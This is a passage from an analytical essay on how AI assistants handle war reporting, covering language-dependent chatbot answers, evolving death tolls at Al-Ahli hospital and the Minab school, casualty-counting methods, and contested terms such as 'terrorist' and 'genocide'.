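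Waight and colleagues answered part of the objection by replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese as the baseline. Governments in countries with less press freedom still got more favorable answers in their own languages, so the choice of English as the baseline did not create that pattern. But this doesn't show that the English answer to any particular question is right. Steinert and Kazenwadel left out wars involving English-speaking countries because models work so much better in English, so their study can't show whether ChatGPT reported fewer deaths from American airstrikes in English than in Pashto or Arabic. That comparison is worth making now for American strikes in Iran, in English and Persian.

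The facts of a war are the same in every language, even when a chatbot's answers differ. Steinert and Kazenwadel could show that GPT-3.5's death tolls were too high without relying on its English answers, because they compared the tolls with Arabic news reports and with a database that identifies the sources for its entries. That database relies on international media and will have gaps, but other researchers can check and correct it.

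The objection also counts against an easy remedy, in which a company would translate every question into English behind the scenes, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove a visible symptom without removing institutions' influence over the training text. Speakers of every language would then get the same answer, which would miss or play down whatever English-language sources did.

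An assistant would do better to search in the languages of both sides and at least one other, and to reach one conclusion from everything it finds. In a test of how closely assistants follow the Iranian state's narrative, the website Gazzetta found that seven models scored nearly alike when they all worked from the same search results. A single AI model did the scoring, with no human check, but the result suggests that giving assistants the same pages whatever language the user writes in could bring their answers closer together. Someone who asked in Turkish about a strike on a Kurdish village would then receive the Kurdish and international reports, each attributed, even if no Turkish newspaper had covered it.

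## Breaking news and death tolls: stating what is not yet known

Searching in several languages doesn't help in the first hours after an explosion, when reporters may not yet know who caused it or how many people died. An accurate answer at that point leaves both questions open. But as evidence arrives, continuing to say "accounts differ" becomes misleading too. Evidence arrived at different speeds after an explosion at a hospital in Gaza in 2023 and a strike on a school in Iran in 2026.

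### Al-Ahli hospital, Gaza City

On the evening of 17 October 2023, something exploded in the car park of Al-Ahli hospital, where displaced families were sheltering. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and soon put the death toll at 500. Israel's army first said it was investigating, then blamed a stray rocket fired by Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group allied with Hamas, denied responsibility.

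According to Poynter (2023), the *New York Times* led its website with "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says" and later changed the headline to report that the two sides blamed each other. Six days after the explosion, TheWrap reports, the paper's editors wrote in a note that the first versions had attributed the accusation to Palestinian officials and mentioned Israel's investigation. They still concluded that the coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could yet verify them.

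Attribution alone was therefore not enough. A reader who sees "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital" in large type has already been told that Israel did it before reaching the source. An assistant makes the same mistake if it opens with the accusation and names the accuser afterwards. It could instead open with what was known that evening, that an explosion had killed many people at the hospital.

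Stoll (2023) criticized the note in *New York Times Editors’ Note on Gaza Hospital Coverage Is as Phony*, disputing the newspaper's statement that it had fixed the headline within two hours. Pompilio and Wittes (2023) wrote in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected* that official bodies had performed far worse than the *Times*. An assistant's search can therefore return a corrected newspaper article alongside an uncorrected official statement, and the official page may look more authoritative.

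After a week, more evidence was available. Photographs showed a shallow crater, burnt cars and hospital buildings still standing, which does not fit a large bomb dropped from an aircraft. American intelligence officials had high confidence that Israel had not caused the explosion, but low confidence that Islamic Jihad in particular had fired the rocket. French military intelligence also thought a Palestinian rocket was the most likely cause. UnHerd's *New York Times apologises for Gaza coverage* (2023), published that week, called it a Hamas rocket, but the American officials had not concluded that. The Americans estimated 100 to 300 deaths, probably nearer 100, while the ministry had settled on 471.

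The United States and France are friendly to Israel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two neutral inquiries would be. The *Times* also found that a video clip cited by Israeli and American officials showed a different projectile, which had exploded miles from the hospital. This removed one piece of evidence for the rocket without adding any for an air strike. In November 2023 Human Rights Watch, which has often accused Israel of war crimes, concluded that the cause was apparently a rocket of a kind Palestinian groups commonly use. It could not corroborate the figure of 471, which it thought was out of proportion to the visible damage. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, has since disputed Israel's account. Hamas controlled the site but never produced fragments of the weapon.

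More than three years later, the best short answer is still "probably a misfired Palestinian rocket". This reflects the evidence better than "nobody knows", but the evidence isn't strong enough to drop "probably".

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, traced how the reported toll changed. Within hours, one Iranian state outlet reported 40 dead and Minab's governor reported 51. The next day an education official put the toll at 149, and state media soon reported 168. Doctors at the local hospital had counted at least 108 bodies by the first evening and thought there were more, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs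 a U.S. strike* (2026).

The first official figures at Minab were much too low, but those at Al-Ahli were probably much too high. An assistant therefore can't correct an early toll by assuming that officials always exaggerate.

Iran's government then turned 168 into a symbol. The country's footballers wore the number on their jackets when they arrived at the World Cup, and its negotiating team named itself "Minab 168". But in April the county prosecutor announced that after detailed investigation, including DNA tests, the toll was 156. That total included a six-month-old fetus, which some counts would leave out. The lower figure deserves more weight than the original because it came from a more thorough check and contradicted a number the government was using. Airwars compared the prosecutor's names with independent sources and kept adding names of its own. It now has names for 157 of the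 dead, 123 of them children, and gives 168 as its upper limit.

Old death tolls can keep circulating after a correction. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) still gave the toll as about 180. Even the Airwars page has an older passage, below the current total, that gives a minimum of 152. An assistant that retrieved only that passage would report an outdated figure from a good source.

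The evidence about responsibility also came in stages. Iran blamed the United States, President Trump blamed Iran, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. Within the first week, Reuters reported that American military investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible, though the assessment was tentative. On 8 March an Iranian news agency released a video of a cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, with smoke apparently already rising from the school. The Intercept (2026) reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war. The video came from one of the warring sides and did not show the school being hit, but anyone could check the missile's shape.

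By 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The next day, Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) gave outdated intelligence as the probable reason. The school had once been part of the base. An official later told the agency that an analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who chose targets did not know.

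From about that date, an assistant could accurately say "probably an American missile", and it would have been false balance to say "each side blames the other". The military had no motive to invent a finding against itself, and the video supported the finding. In late June Trump still said "I don't think it was us", but he also said he had not read the Pentagon's report. An assistant can mention his denial but should add that the US military had by then said the attack "correlated" with its own strikes on the base.

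The Pentagon's inquiry has taken much longer than the research outsiders did without its files. KEYT reported in July that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked for the complete report by 20 July. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would stay unpublished until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. It was still unpublished on 26 November, the date of O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

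Iran has obstructed investigators too. It kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day, and a UN fact-finding mission asked to visit the site but did not get permission, according to The Jerusalem Post.

| When | What an accurate answer could say about Al-Ahli | What an accurate answer could say about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| First day | An explosion killed many people. Gaza's health ministry blames Israel and reports 500 dead. Israel blames a Palestinian rocket. Neither claim has independent support yet. | A school was hit during American and Israeli strikes. Iranian officials report 40 to 51 dead, and the number is rising. Iran blames the United States, which has not accepted responsibility. |
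| After a week | Probably a Palestinian rocket, by American and French assessments. Estimates of the dead run from 100 to 471. | Probably an American strike, by a tentative US military assessment that anonymous officials described. Iranian state media report 168 dead. |
| After months | Still probably a Palestinian rocket, though nobody has published fragments. The toll remains uncertain. | An American missile hit the school. Researchers have named 157 of the dead. The Pentagon has not published its findings. |

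Hamas's accusation was probably wrong and Iran's was right. On the first day, an assistant could not have told them apart from which government was speaking, since both had a strong motive to blame an enemy. In each case, the side implicated by later evidence also held evidence that it did not release. That counts slightly against Hamas and the Pentagon, because each would have gained from publishing proof that cleared it. But they may have had other reasons for secrecy, so the case against either should rest mainly on what outsiders could examine.

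### Grok during the June 2025 war

Israel and Iran had fought a shorter war in June 2025. X, the social network where xAI runs Grok, had let users tag Grok in any thread since March, and during the war many people asked it about posts as they appeared. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, examined how Grok performed. Between 12 and 15 June, Grok published roughly 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish. DFRLab used another model to identify the nearly 130,000 about the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

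One user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, said it was real, and challenged people to check it with Grok. It drew more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. In 31% of its replies before other X users attached a correction, called a community note, Grok accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that did not appear in the video. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

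Before the note appeared, two users who asked Grok the same question could get opposite answers, and neither could have known that the other's was different. Grok did better once people had checked the video. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some of its replies still treated the video as real.

Reliable news sources did not always help. When users asked about a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok relied on reports from CBS News, CNN and *Newsweek*. Those outlets had correctly reported that Iran was firing missiles at Israel, which made the video plausible but did not show whether it was real. To verify footage, someone has to match the buildings to a known place, find the earliest copy or obtain the original file. An assistant that has done none of these can say that strikes took place but that it has no evidence about whether the video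 is real.

In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said it could not verify a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. That was better than guessing, but Grok could have added that the user who posted the claim had made the same post earlier as an April Fool's joke, which was a good reason to disbelieve it. An assistant should also say where a claim came from, because "I can't verify that" is accurate both for a joke and for a credible report that nobody has confirmed yet.

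DFRLab chose viral cases, so its 31% is not Grok's error rate for the whole war, and Grok has changed since. Demand for checking was high. EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) reports that 212 of the 1,502 articles a network of European fact-checkers counted that June were about the conflict, more than on any other topic.

Evidence from the 2026 war is less direct. The assistants in NPR's July test debunked most of the false narratives, some of which came from Iran or its allies. But NewsGuard had already identified all of these narratives, so the assistants' position was closer to Grok's after the community note than before it.

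Coverage of Minab also shows how trusting headlines could mislead an assistant. The Daily Beast's *Military Secretly Admits U.S. Role in Girls School Bomb Horror* reported a preliminary assessment that its sources called tentative. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) was about an unreleased review that reportedly listed outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff and reliance on an AI targeting system. The Pentagon had made neither admission publicly, but an assistant that summarised the headlines would tell users that it had.

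### How people count the dead

A death toll can change because more people die, searchers find more bodies, or someone counts differently. Researchers use four main methods to count deaths.

Hospitals and morgues record the bodies that reach them, ideally with a name, age and identity number. These lists are good evidence that the people on them died, but they miss bodies under rubble and people whom relatives bury privately. They also get worse as fighting destroys the hospitals that keep them.

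Groups such as Airwars build lists of victims' names from obituaries, social media, local news and interviews. A careful list gives a minimum death toll, because other people can check each name. It can miss poor or isolated victims if nobody writes about them.

In a household survey, researchers ask a random sample of families to list who lived with them before the war and who has since died. They then scale the result up to the whole population. This method can count deaths that no list recorded, but it misses families with no survivors, and a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

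The fourth method, capture-recapture, estimates how many deaths are missing from incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see how many carry a mark. With two lists of the dead, the formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of names on the two lists, m is the number of names on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, an obituary list has 500, and 300 people are on both. The hospital list contains 300 of the 500 people in the obituaries, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all the dead, its 600 names imply a total of 1,000:

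N = 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

The lists have 800 different names between them, so about 200 people are on neither. The margin of error from chance alone would be about 50 either way.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If families wrote obituaries mainly for people whom the hospital had missed, the overlap might fall from 300 names to 200, and the estimate would rise to 1,500 even if the true total were still 1,000. If deaths in the city centre tended to appear on both lists while deaths in outlying villages appeared on neither, the overlap might be 400 and the estimate only 750. A researcher who failed to match 50 of the 300 shared names, perhaps because of different spellings, would estimate 1,200 deaths. All of these errors are larger than the margin of error from chance, so a narrow range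 does not prove that an estimate is right.

With three or more lists, researchers can test for some kinds of dependence between the lists and adjust for them. No adjustment fully corrects for people who had almost no chance of appearing on any list.

### The death toll in Gaza

Gaza's health ministry first counted deaths from hospital and morgue records. As hospitals failed, it added an online form for relatives to report deaths. It counts people killed by the violence, without separating civilians from fighters. Its main total excludes unrecovered bodies and most people who died of disease or lack of medical care.

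In January 2025 Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published a capture-recapture estimate in *The Lancet*. They compared the hospital list, the online form and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury up to 30 June 2024, with a range of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had counted 37,877, about 41% fewer.

The lists may not have been independent. Relatives had more reason to fill in the form if a hospital had not recorded the death, which would raise the estimate. An air strike that killed a whole extended family could leave nobody to fill in the form or write an obituary, which would lower it. The researchers modelled the overlaps among the three lists, but a check by another method was still valuable.

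Michael Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households and estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with a range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count was then about 45,800. If the ministry had kept missing the same share of deaths as in the *Lancet* estimate, the total by then would have been about 78,000, which is within the survey's range. Surveys and matched lists have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the ministry's count was too low.

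An assistant asked about "the Lancet figure" also has to know which one the user means. A letter in the same journal in July 2024 suggested that up to 186,000 deaths or more could eventually be attributable to the war. This projection started from a ministry count of 37,396 deaths and assumed four indirect deaths, from causes such as disease, for each direct one. Spagat's survey found about 8,500 non-violent deaths beyond the number expected in peacetime, or roughly one for every nine violent deaths. More indirect deaths may have followed, but an answer that says "*The Lancet* found 186,000 dead" is wrong because it presents a projection as a count.

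Israeli officials object that the ministry belongs to Hamas's government, that its lists contain errors, and that its total does not separate fighters from civilians. The last objection is correct, so it is inaccurate to describe the total as a count of civilians. Israel's figures for dead fighters need the same caution. By early 2025, its officials were claiming about 20,000. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence database had listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May. The army disputed the report.

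The ministry's lists have also contained errors. In 2025 it removed thousands of names from earlier lists, saying that some of those people had died naturally or were alive in detention. But critics have also misread the records. In May 2024 a UN office began reporting how many identified victims were women and children, replacing higher figures that included unidentified victims. Some commentators said the UN had halved the number of dead women and children, but the overall toll had not fallen, and about 10,000 of the dead still lacked full identification.

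In late January 2026, Israeli media reported that the army accepted an estimate of about 70,000 deaths, close to the ministry's count of about 71,700. The army replied that the reports did not reflect its official data. An accurate answer would attribute the 70,000 figure to media reports of a military briefing and would not say that Israel had officially endorsed the ministry's count.

### When "Hamas-run" informs and when it misleads

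Hamas governed Gaza when the war began, and the health ministry was part of its government, so "Hamas-run ministry" can be an accurate way to attribute the figures. Readers should know that one of the warring sides controls them. But many readers also take the phrase as a signal to distrust the figures, and whether that distrust is justified depends on how accurate the ministry's past figures have been.

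The Gaza health ministry's overall death tolls have mostly been reliable. After the 2014 war, the ministry counted 2,310 Palestinian deaths, the UN 2,251 and Israel's government 2,125. In October 2023, after President Biden said he had no confidence in Palestinian figures, the ministry published 6,747 names with identity numbers, which Israel could check because it controls Gaza's population registry. The ministry's early tolls for single events, such as the Al-Ahli hospital explosion, have been less reliable.

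"The Hamas-run ministry claims 70,000 dead" omits this context and encourages readers to dismiss the number. An assistant could say that Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas government, has recorded about 70,000 deaths, most of them by name, and that outside studies suggest the true number is higher. For the Al-Ahli hospital explosion, it should attribute the figure of 471 to the ministry and explain why investigators doubt it. Stoll uses "Hamas Health Ministry Death Count" in the headline as shorthand for something fake, which extends a justified doubt about one event to every figure the ministry publishes.

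Assistants should apply the same test to other governments' figures. In November 2023 Israel lowered its estimate of deaths in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October from 1,400 to about 1,200, partly because some of the bodies were those of attackers. Like the Iranian prosecutor's revision at Minab, the correction showed that identifying badly damaged bodies takes time, not that Israel had invented the massacre.

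### Soldiers' deaths in Russia and Ukraine

Armies have more control over information about dead soldiers than about dead civilians, and more reason to hide it. Russia last published a total for its own dead, 5,937, in September 2022. President Zelensky said in December 2024 that 43,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died, but UALosses, an anonymous project that collects obituaries and other records, had already listed more names than that. Both governments also publish very large figures for enemy losses. In December 2024 Russia's defence minister put Ukraine's losses at almost a million, and by the end of the year Ukraine's General Staff put Russia's at about 790,000.

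Those two figures combine killed and wounded, though people often repeat them as deaths. Better sources exist for Russian deaths alone. By February 2025, the Russian news site Mediazona and the BBC had confirmed about 95,000 deaths by name from obituaries, graves and official notices. Mediazona and Meduza, another independent outlet, estimated that the full number was about 165,000 by the end of 2024. They based this on an unusual rise in inheritance cases opened for dead men, and adjusted for soldiers who leave no such case.

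The three Russian numbers, 95,000, 165,000 and 790,000, are compatible. The first is a minimum number of deaths, the second is an estimate of deaths, and the third is Ukraine's claim about killed and wounded together. An assistant that presented them as rival death tolls would wrongly imply that the sources disagree, when they are measuring different things. If it gave the independent estimate for Russia but only Zelensky's figure for Ukraine, it would make Ukraine's losses look smaller. Where it has only an official figure for one side, it should warn the user that the two sides' figures are not comparable.

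### What a provisional answer needs

A good provisional answer gives the date of its information, a range, the people who supplied each figure and the evidence still missing. For Minab, it might read as follows:

> As of 26 November 2026, the evidence shows that an American missile hit the school on 28 February. Iran's prosecutor counts 156 dead. Airwars has identified 157 by name and puts the upper limit at 168. Anonymous US officials blame outdated intelligence. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and nobody has established how many missiles hit the school.

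An assistant should date a death toll by its evidence rather than by the conversation, because a page retrieved today may contain last spring's number. Any range it gives should come from counts of the same thing. The figures of 156 and 168 can form a range because both are estimates of everyone who died, but 123 is Airwars' count of children and belongs in a separate sentence. If a user asks for a single number, an assistant can give the best-supported one and say "at least" when it comes from a list of names. It should give the same number in Persian as in English, unlike the older ChatGPT model, whose tolls changed with the language.

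An AI assistant should name the specific evidence that is missing. If it says of the Minab strike that "the Pentagon has not published its investigation", the user knows which document to look for and that the cause given for the strike may change when it appears. "The situation is still developing" is uninformative because it would have been true of Minab on any day since February.

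## Choosing words: genocide, terrorist, invasion, annexation

An assistant that has the date, the attacker and the death toll right must still use judgement in choosing its words. "Russian troops entered Ukraine" and "Russian troops invaded Ukraine" are both true, but the first omits the use of force. That omission plays down what one side did, so the milder sentence is no more neutral. An assistant can't avoid judgement by choosing softer words, but it can work out what each word implies and check whether the evidence supports it.

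### Three kinds of label

"Invasion" describes an army entering someone else's territory in force, against the will of whoever governs it, and outsiders can usually check whether this has happened. The word fits what Russia did in Ukraine in 2022, what an American-led coalition did in Iraq in 2003 and what Israel did in Gaza in October 2023, whatever reasons each government gave. It also fits Ukraine's attack into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, which many newspapers called an "incursion". That invasion may well have been lawful, because Ukraine was defending itself, and the word does not imply otherwise. An assistant that uses "invasion" only for armies it disapproves of is expressing disapproval rather than describing what happened.

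"Annexation" is a legal label, but it is fairly easy to apply, because a state annexes territory when it declares the territory part of itself. Russia did this with Crimea in 2014 and with four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022, and 143 states then voted for a UN resolution rejecting the second claim. Israel extended its law to Syria's Golan Heights in 1981. The legislation avoided the word "annexation", but the UN Security Council declared the move null and void. The United States recognised Israel's claim in 2019, but few other governments have. An assistant that says Russia annexed Crimea should also say that Israel annexed the Golan Heights, and should add in both cases that most governments reject the claim.

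"Genocide" is also a legal label, but one that is much harder to apply, because it depends on what the perpetrators intended. "Terrorist" both describes how a group fights and condemns the group, so a listener can't easily accept the description without the condemnation.

### The BBC and "terrorist"

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, British ministers and newspaper columnists asked why the BBC would not call the attackers terrorists. John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, replied in *Why BBC doesn't call Hamas militants 'terrorists'* that "terrorism" is a loaded word, which people use about groups they disapprove of morally, and that it isn't the BBC's job to tell people whom to support and whom to condemn. The BBC reports that the British and other governments call Hamas a terrorist organisation, and it broadcasts guests who use the word. Press Gazette, a trade publication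 for journalists, reported that the BBC had followed the same rule in earlier wars between Israel and Hamas.

Critics replied that leaving the word out is also a judgement. A presenter at another broadcaster made this argument against the BBC in Reaction and called the word accurate. The British government made a similar point in a statement that the Conservative MP Angela Richardson (2023) published. It accepted that the BBC sets its own editorial policy, but thought that accurate labels help audiences understand what happened.

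Attribution can also sound like doubt. A column carried by AOL objected when a BBC presenter, referring to Israel's prime minister, said "the group he calls terrorists", because the phrase made the label sound like one man's opinion. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, complained that "militant" is also a loaded word. The BBC partly conceded this point later in October 2023, when it stopped using "militants" as its standard description of Hamas. It has kept the rule on "terrorist", according to Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict*.

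The critics are right that the word has a factual core. Most definitions of terrorism involve deliberately killing or injuring civilians to frighten a population or coerce a government. Gunmen who shot people at a music festival and in their homes fit that description. But governments don't follow such a definition when they apply the word. Nelson Mandela was on an American terrorism watch list until 2008. In 2019 the United States listed Iran's Revolutionary Guards as terrorists, and Iran gave American forces in the region the same label. Russia's supreme court added Ukraine's Azov regiment to its own list in 2022. An assistant would be taking a side if it adopted only Western lists, and adopting every government's list would mean calling forces on both sides of many wars terrorists.

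The BBC's rule is therefore a good one for assistants if they attribute the label precisely. "Hamas, which Britain, the United States and the EU list as a terrorist organisation" is a checkable fact, while "the group Netanyahu calls terrorists" is misleading because many governments share the view. An assistant should then say what the group did, since "Hamas gunmen deliberately killed hundreds of civilians" is more informative than "terrorist" and no less critical of Hamas. It should describe any army's deliberate killing of civilians just as directly.

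Attributing a contested word to its speaker helps only if the software preserves the attribution. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models labelled bias in news headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and the Palestinians. The models had trouble telling a quoted speaker's view from the writer's. A model that grades other models' answers could therefore mark "Netanyahu called them terrorists" as biased against Palestinians, and an assistant that summarises the sentence could omit that the word was Netanyahu's.

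### What the law means by genocide

The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists five acts:

- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- taking measures to prevent births in it
- forcibly moving its children to another group

Acts such as killing are genocide if the people responsible intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part. Courts read "in part" to mean a substantial part. There is no minimum number of deaths, and even a very high number isn't enough without that intent. The Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Karadžić and Mladić of genocide in Bosnian towns other than Srebrenica, but convicted them of crimes against humanity there.

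A military campaign can be unlawful without being genocide. An army that sets out to drive a population from its land, or to punish it collectively, may commit grave crimes even if it does not intend to destroy the group.

Leaders seldom announce that they intend to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer intent from what those leaders' forces did. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, requires "fully conclusive" evidence. If the Court relies on a pattern of conduct, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable explanation for it. Months before the Court's latest ruling, Opinio Juris (2026), a blog on international law, argued that these standards are designed to make findings of genocide rare. *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (Amos, 2026) describes the two earlier cases. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent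 the Srebrenica genocide but had not committed it, and in 2015 it rejected Croatia's and Serbia's claims against each other.

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled for the first time that a state had committed genocide. The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), concerns the Myanmar army's attacks in 2017 on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. Myanmar argued that it was fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The Court agreed that the group's attacks had happened but found that much of what the soldiers did made no sense as counter-insurgency.

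The vote was nine to six. The six dissenting judges had heard the same evidence and had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain them. People can therefore disagree about the word "genocide" without doubting that the killings happened.

Other bodies also use the word, and they do so on different terms.

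| Who reaches the conclusion | What they decide | Standard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ, final judgment | Whether a state broke the Genocide Convention | Fully conclusive evidence, with both states entitled to be heard | Binds the two states |
| ICJ, provisional order | Whether people need protection while the case runs | Plausible rights and an urgent risk | Binding, but not a finding of genocide |
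| Criminal court | Whether a person is guilty | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison |
| UN inquiry | What happened and which crimes it points to | Usually "reasonable grounds" | Not binding, but courts may use it |
| Scholars' association | Whether its members agree | A vote | None in law |
| Government | What its own position is | Whatever it chooses | Often sanctions or changes in policy |

### Gaza

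South Africa brought a case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023. The following month, the Court ordered Israel to prevent acts of genocide, to prevent and punish incitement, and to let in aid. Many news reports said the Court had found genocide "plausible". Joan Donoghue, the Court's president at the time, later told the BBC that this was wrong. The judges had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, not that the accusation itself was plausible. An assistant that repeats the claim in those news reports overstates the order. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ sets next phase of South Africa’s Gaza genocide case* (2026) points out that the order is still binding, so dismissing it is also wrong.

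A final judgment in South Africa's genocide case against Israel is years away. Israel filed its defence of about 1,000 pages in March 2026. South Africa's reply is due in November 2027 and Israel's response in May 2029, according to the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* (2026). The Jerusalem Post says hearings are unlikely before late 2029. JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case* reports that South Africa asked for the extra round of arguments and Israel thought it unnecessary, so the delay is not Israel's doing alone.

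Other bodies have already reached conclusions. On 16 September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts, all except the transfer of children, and that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. It is inaccurate to say "the UN ruled that it is genocide", because the commission is not a court and, although the UN Human Rights Council set it up, it is independent and does not speak for the UN as a whole. Two weeks earlier the International Association of Genocide Scholars had passed a resolution to the same effect with 86% of the votes cast, but only about 28% of members voted. Amnesty International reached the same conclusion in 2024, and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem did in 2025. Amnesty International's *Israel/OPT* (2026) maintains that the genocide is continuing.

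Israel rejects all of this. It said in its filing that it had fought Hamas in self-defence and had not targeted civilians, and it called South Africa's accusation a "blood libel", according to JNS's *Israel rejects South Africa's 'blood libel' genocide case*. The United States told the Court that the case lacks evidence of the necessary intent, according to the summary of its declaration in Particle.news' *Israel Files ICJ Counter-Memorial as U.S. Intervenes in South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026). In September, Germany asked the judges to dismiss a separate case in which Nicaragua accuses it of facilitating genocide by supporting Israel, as AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reports.

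Those who conclude that Israel has committed genocide point to the scale of the killing, the restrictions on food and medicine, the destruction of hospitals, and statements by Israeli leaders, such as the defence minister's remark in October 2023 about fighting "human animals". Those who reject the charge say that such remarks referred to Hamas, that Israel warned civilians to leave areas it was about to attack, and that Hamas fought from among civilians. They argue that the aim of defeating Hamas and freeing hostages explains the destruction at least as well as genocidal intent does, even if Israel broke the laws of war. Julia Sebutinde, now the Court's vice-president, took a similar view of intent when she voted against every measure the Court ordered in January 2024.

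The Myanmar judgment has changed this argument but not ended it. Marieke de Hoon, a law professor in Amsterdam, told Reuters that the Court has now rejected the idea that a military aim rules out genocidal intent. The Israeli scholar Yuval Shany said the ruling gives South Africa "more avenues to argue for genocide" (both quoted in *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel*, The Straits Times, 2026). But in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Cohen and Shany object that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

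Marko Milanovic notes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that Myanmar's soldiers mostly killed people who were already in their power, while most deaths in Gaza came from the fighting itself. A killing can count as one of the five acts even if it didn't break the laws of war, but whether an army followed those laws can be evidence of what it intended. Mann, in *After Myanmar* (2026), thinks the ruling makes the legal case against Israel considerably stronger but may also make the judges more cautious when they decide it.

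The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, its former defence minister and a Hamas commander. The two Israelis face allegations of war crimes and crimes against humanity, not genocide. Some lawyers have called the attack of 7 October genocidal too, but no court has found that it was. For this accusation, as for the one against Israel, an assistant should report who makes it and what evidence of intent they offer.

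### The same test for Sudan and Ukraine

In January 2025 the US government determined that the RSF and allied militias had committed genocide in Darfur, where they murdered men and boys because of their ethnicity. In February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported that the RSF's capture of El-Fasher bore the hallmarks of genocide. The ICJ has not examined either claim. Sudan's government sued the United Arab Emirates at the ICJ for allegedly arming the RSF, but the court dismissed the case in May 2025 because the Emirates had not accepted its power to hear such disputes.

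Darfur also shows why it matters who is using the word "genocide". In 2004 the US government said that Sudan's army and its militias were committing genocide there. A few months later a UN commission found mass murder and rape but no government policy of genocide, and added that the crimes might be no less serious than genocide. An assistant that treated the US statement as settling the question would have had to ignore the commission's findings.

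The accusation against Russia often rests on the removal of Ukrainian children to Russia, since forcibly transferring children is one of the five acts. Ukraine's parliament and Canada's House of Commons called Russia's conduct genocide in April 2022. UN investigators have found war crimes and crimes against humanity, and they warned in 2023 that some Russian broadcasts might amount to incitement to genocide. But their main reports up to 2025 did not conclude that Russia had committed genocide. Ukraine's case at the ICJ began as a challenge to Putin's claim that Ukraine was committing genocide in Donbas. The judges decided in 2024 that they could rule on that claim but not on whether the invasion broke the Convention. Just Security's *Gambia v. Myanmar* describes the Myanmar case as a test of legal points that also matter for Russia's war.

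| Place | ICJ on whether genocide happened | UN investigators | Governments and parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Yes, by nine votes to six | Found signs of genocidal intent | US said yes in 2022 |
| Gaza | Case pending | Yes, September 2025 | Divided |
| Darfur | Has not ruled | "Hallmarks of genocide" in El-Fasher | US said yes in 2025 |
| Ukraine | Has not ruled on Russia's conduct | War crimes and crimes against humanity | Several parliaments said yes |

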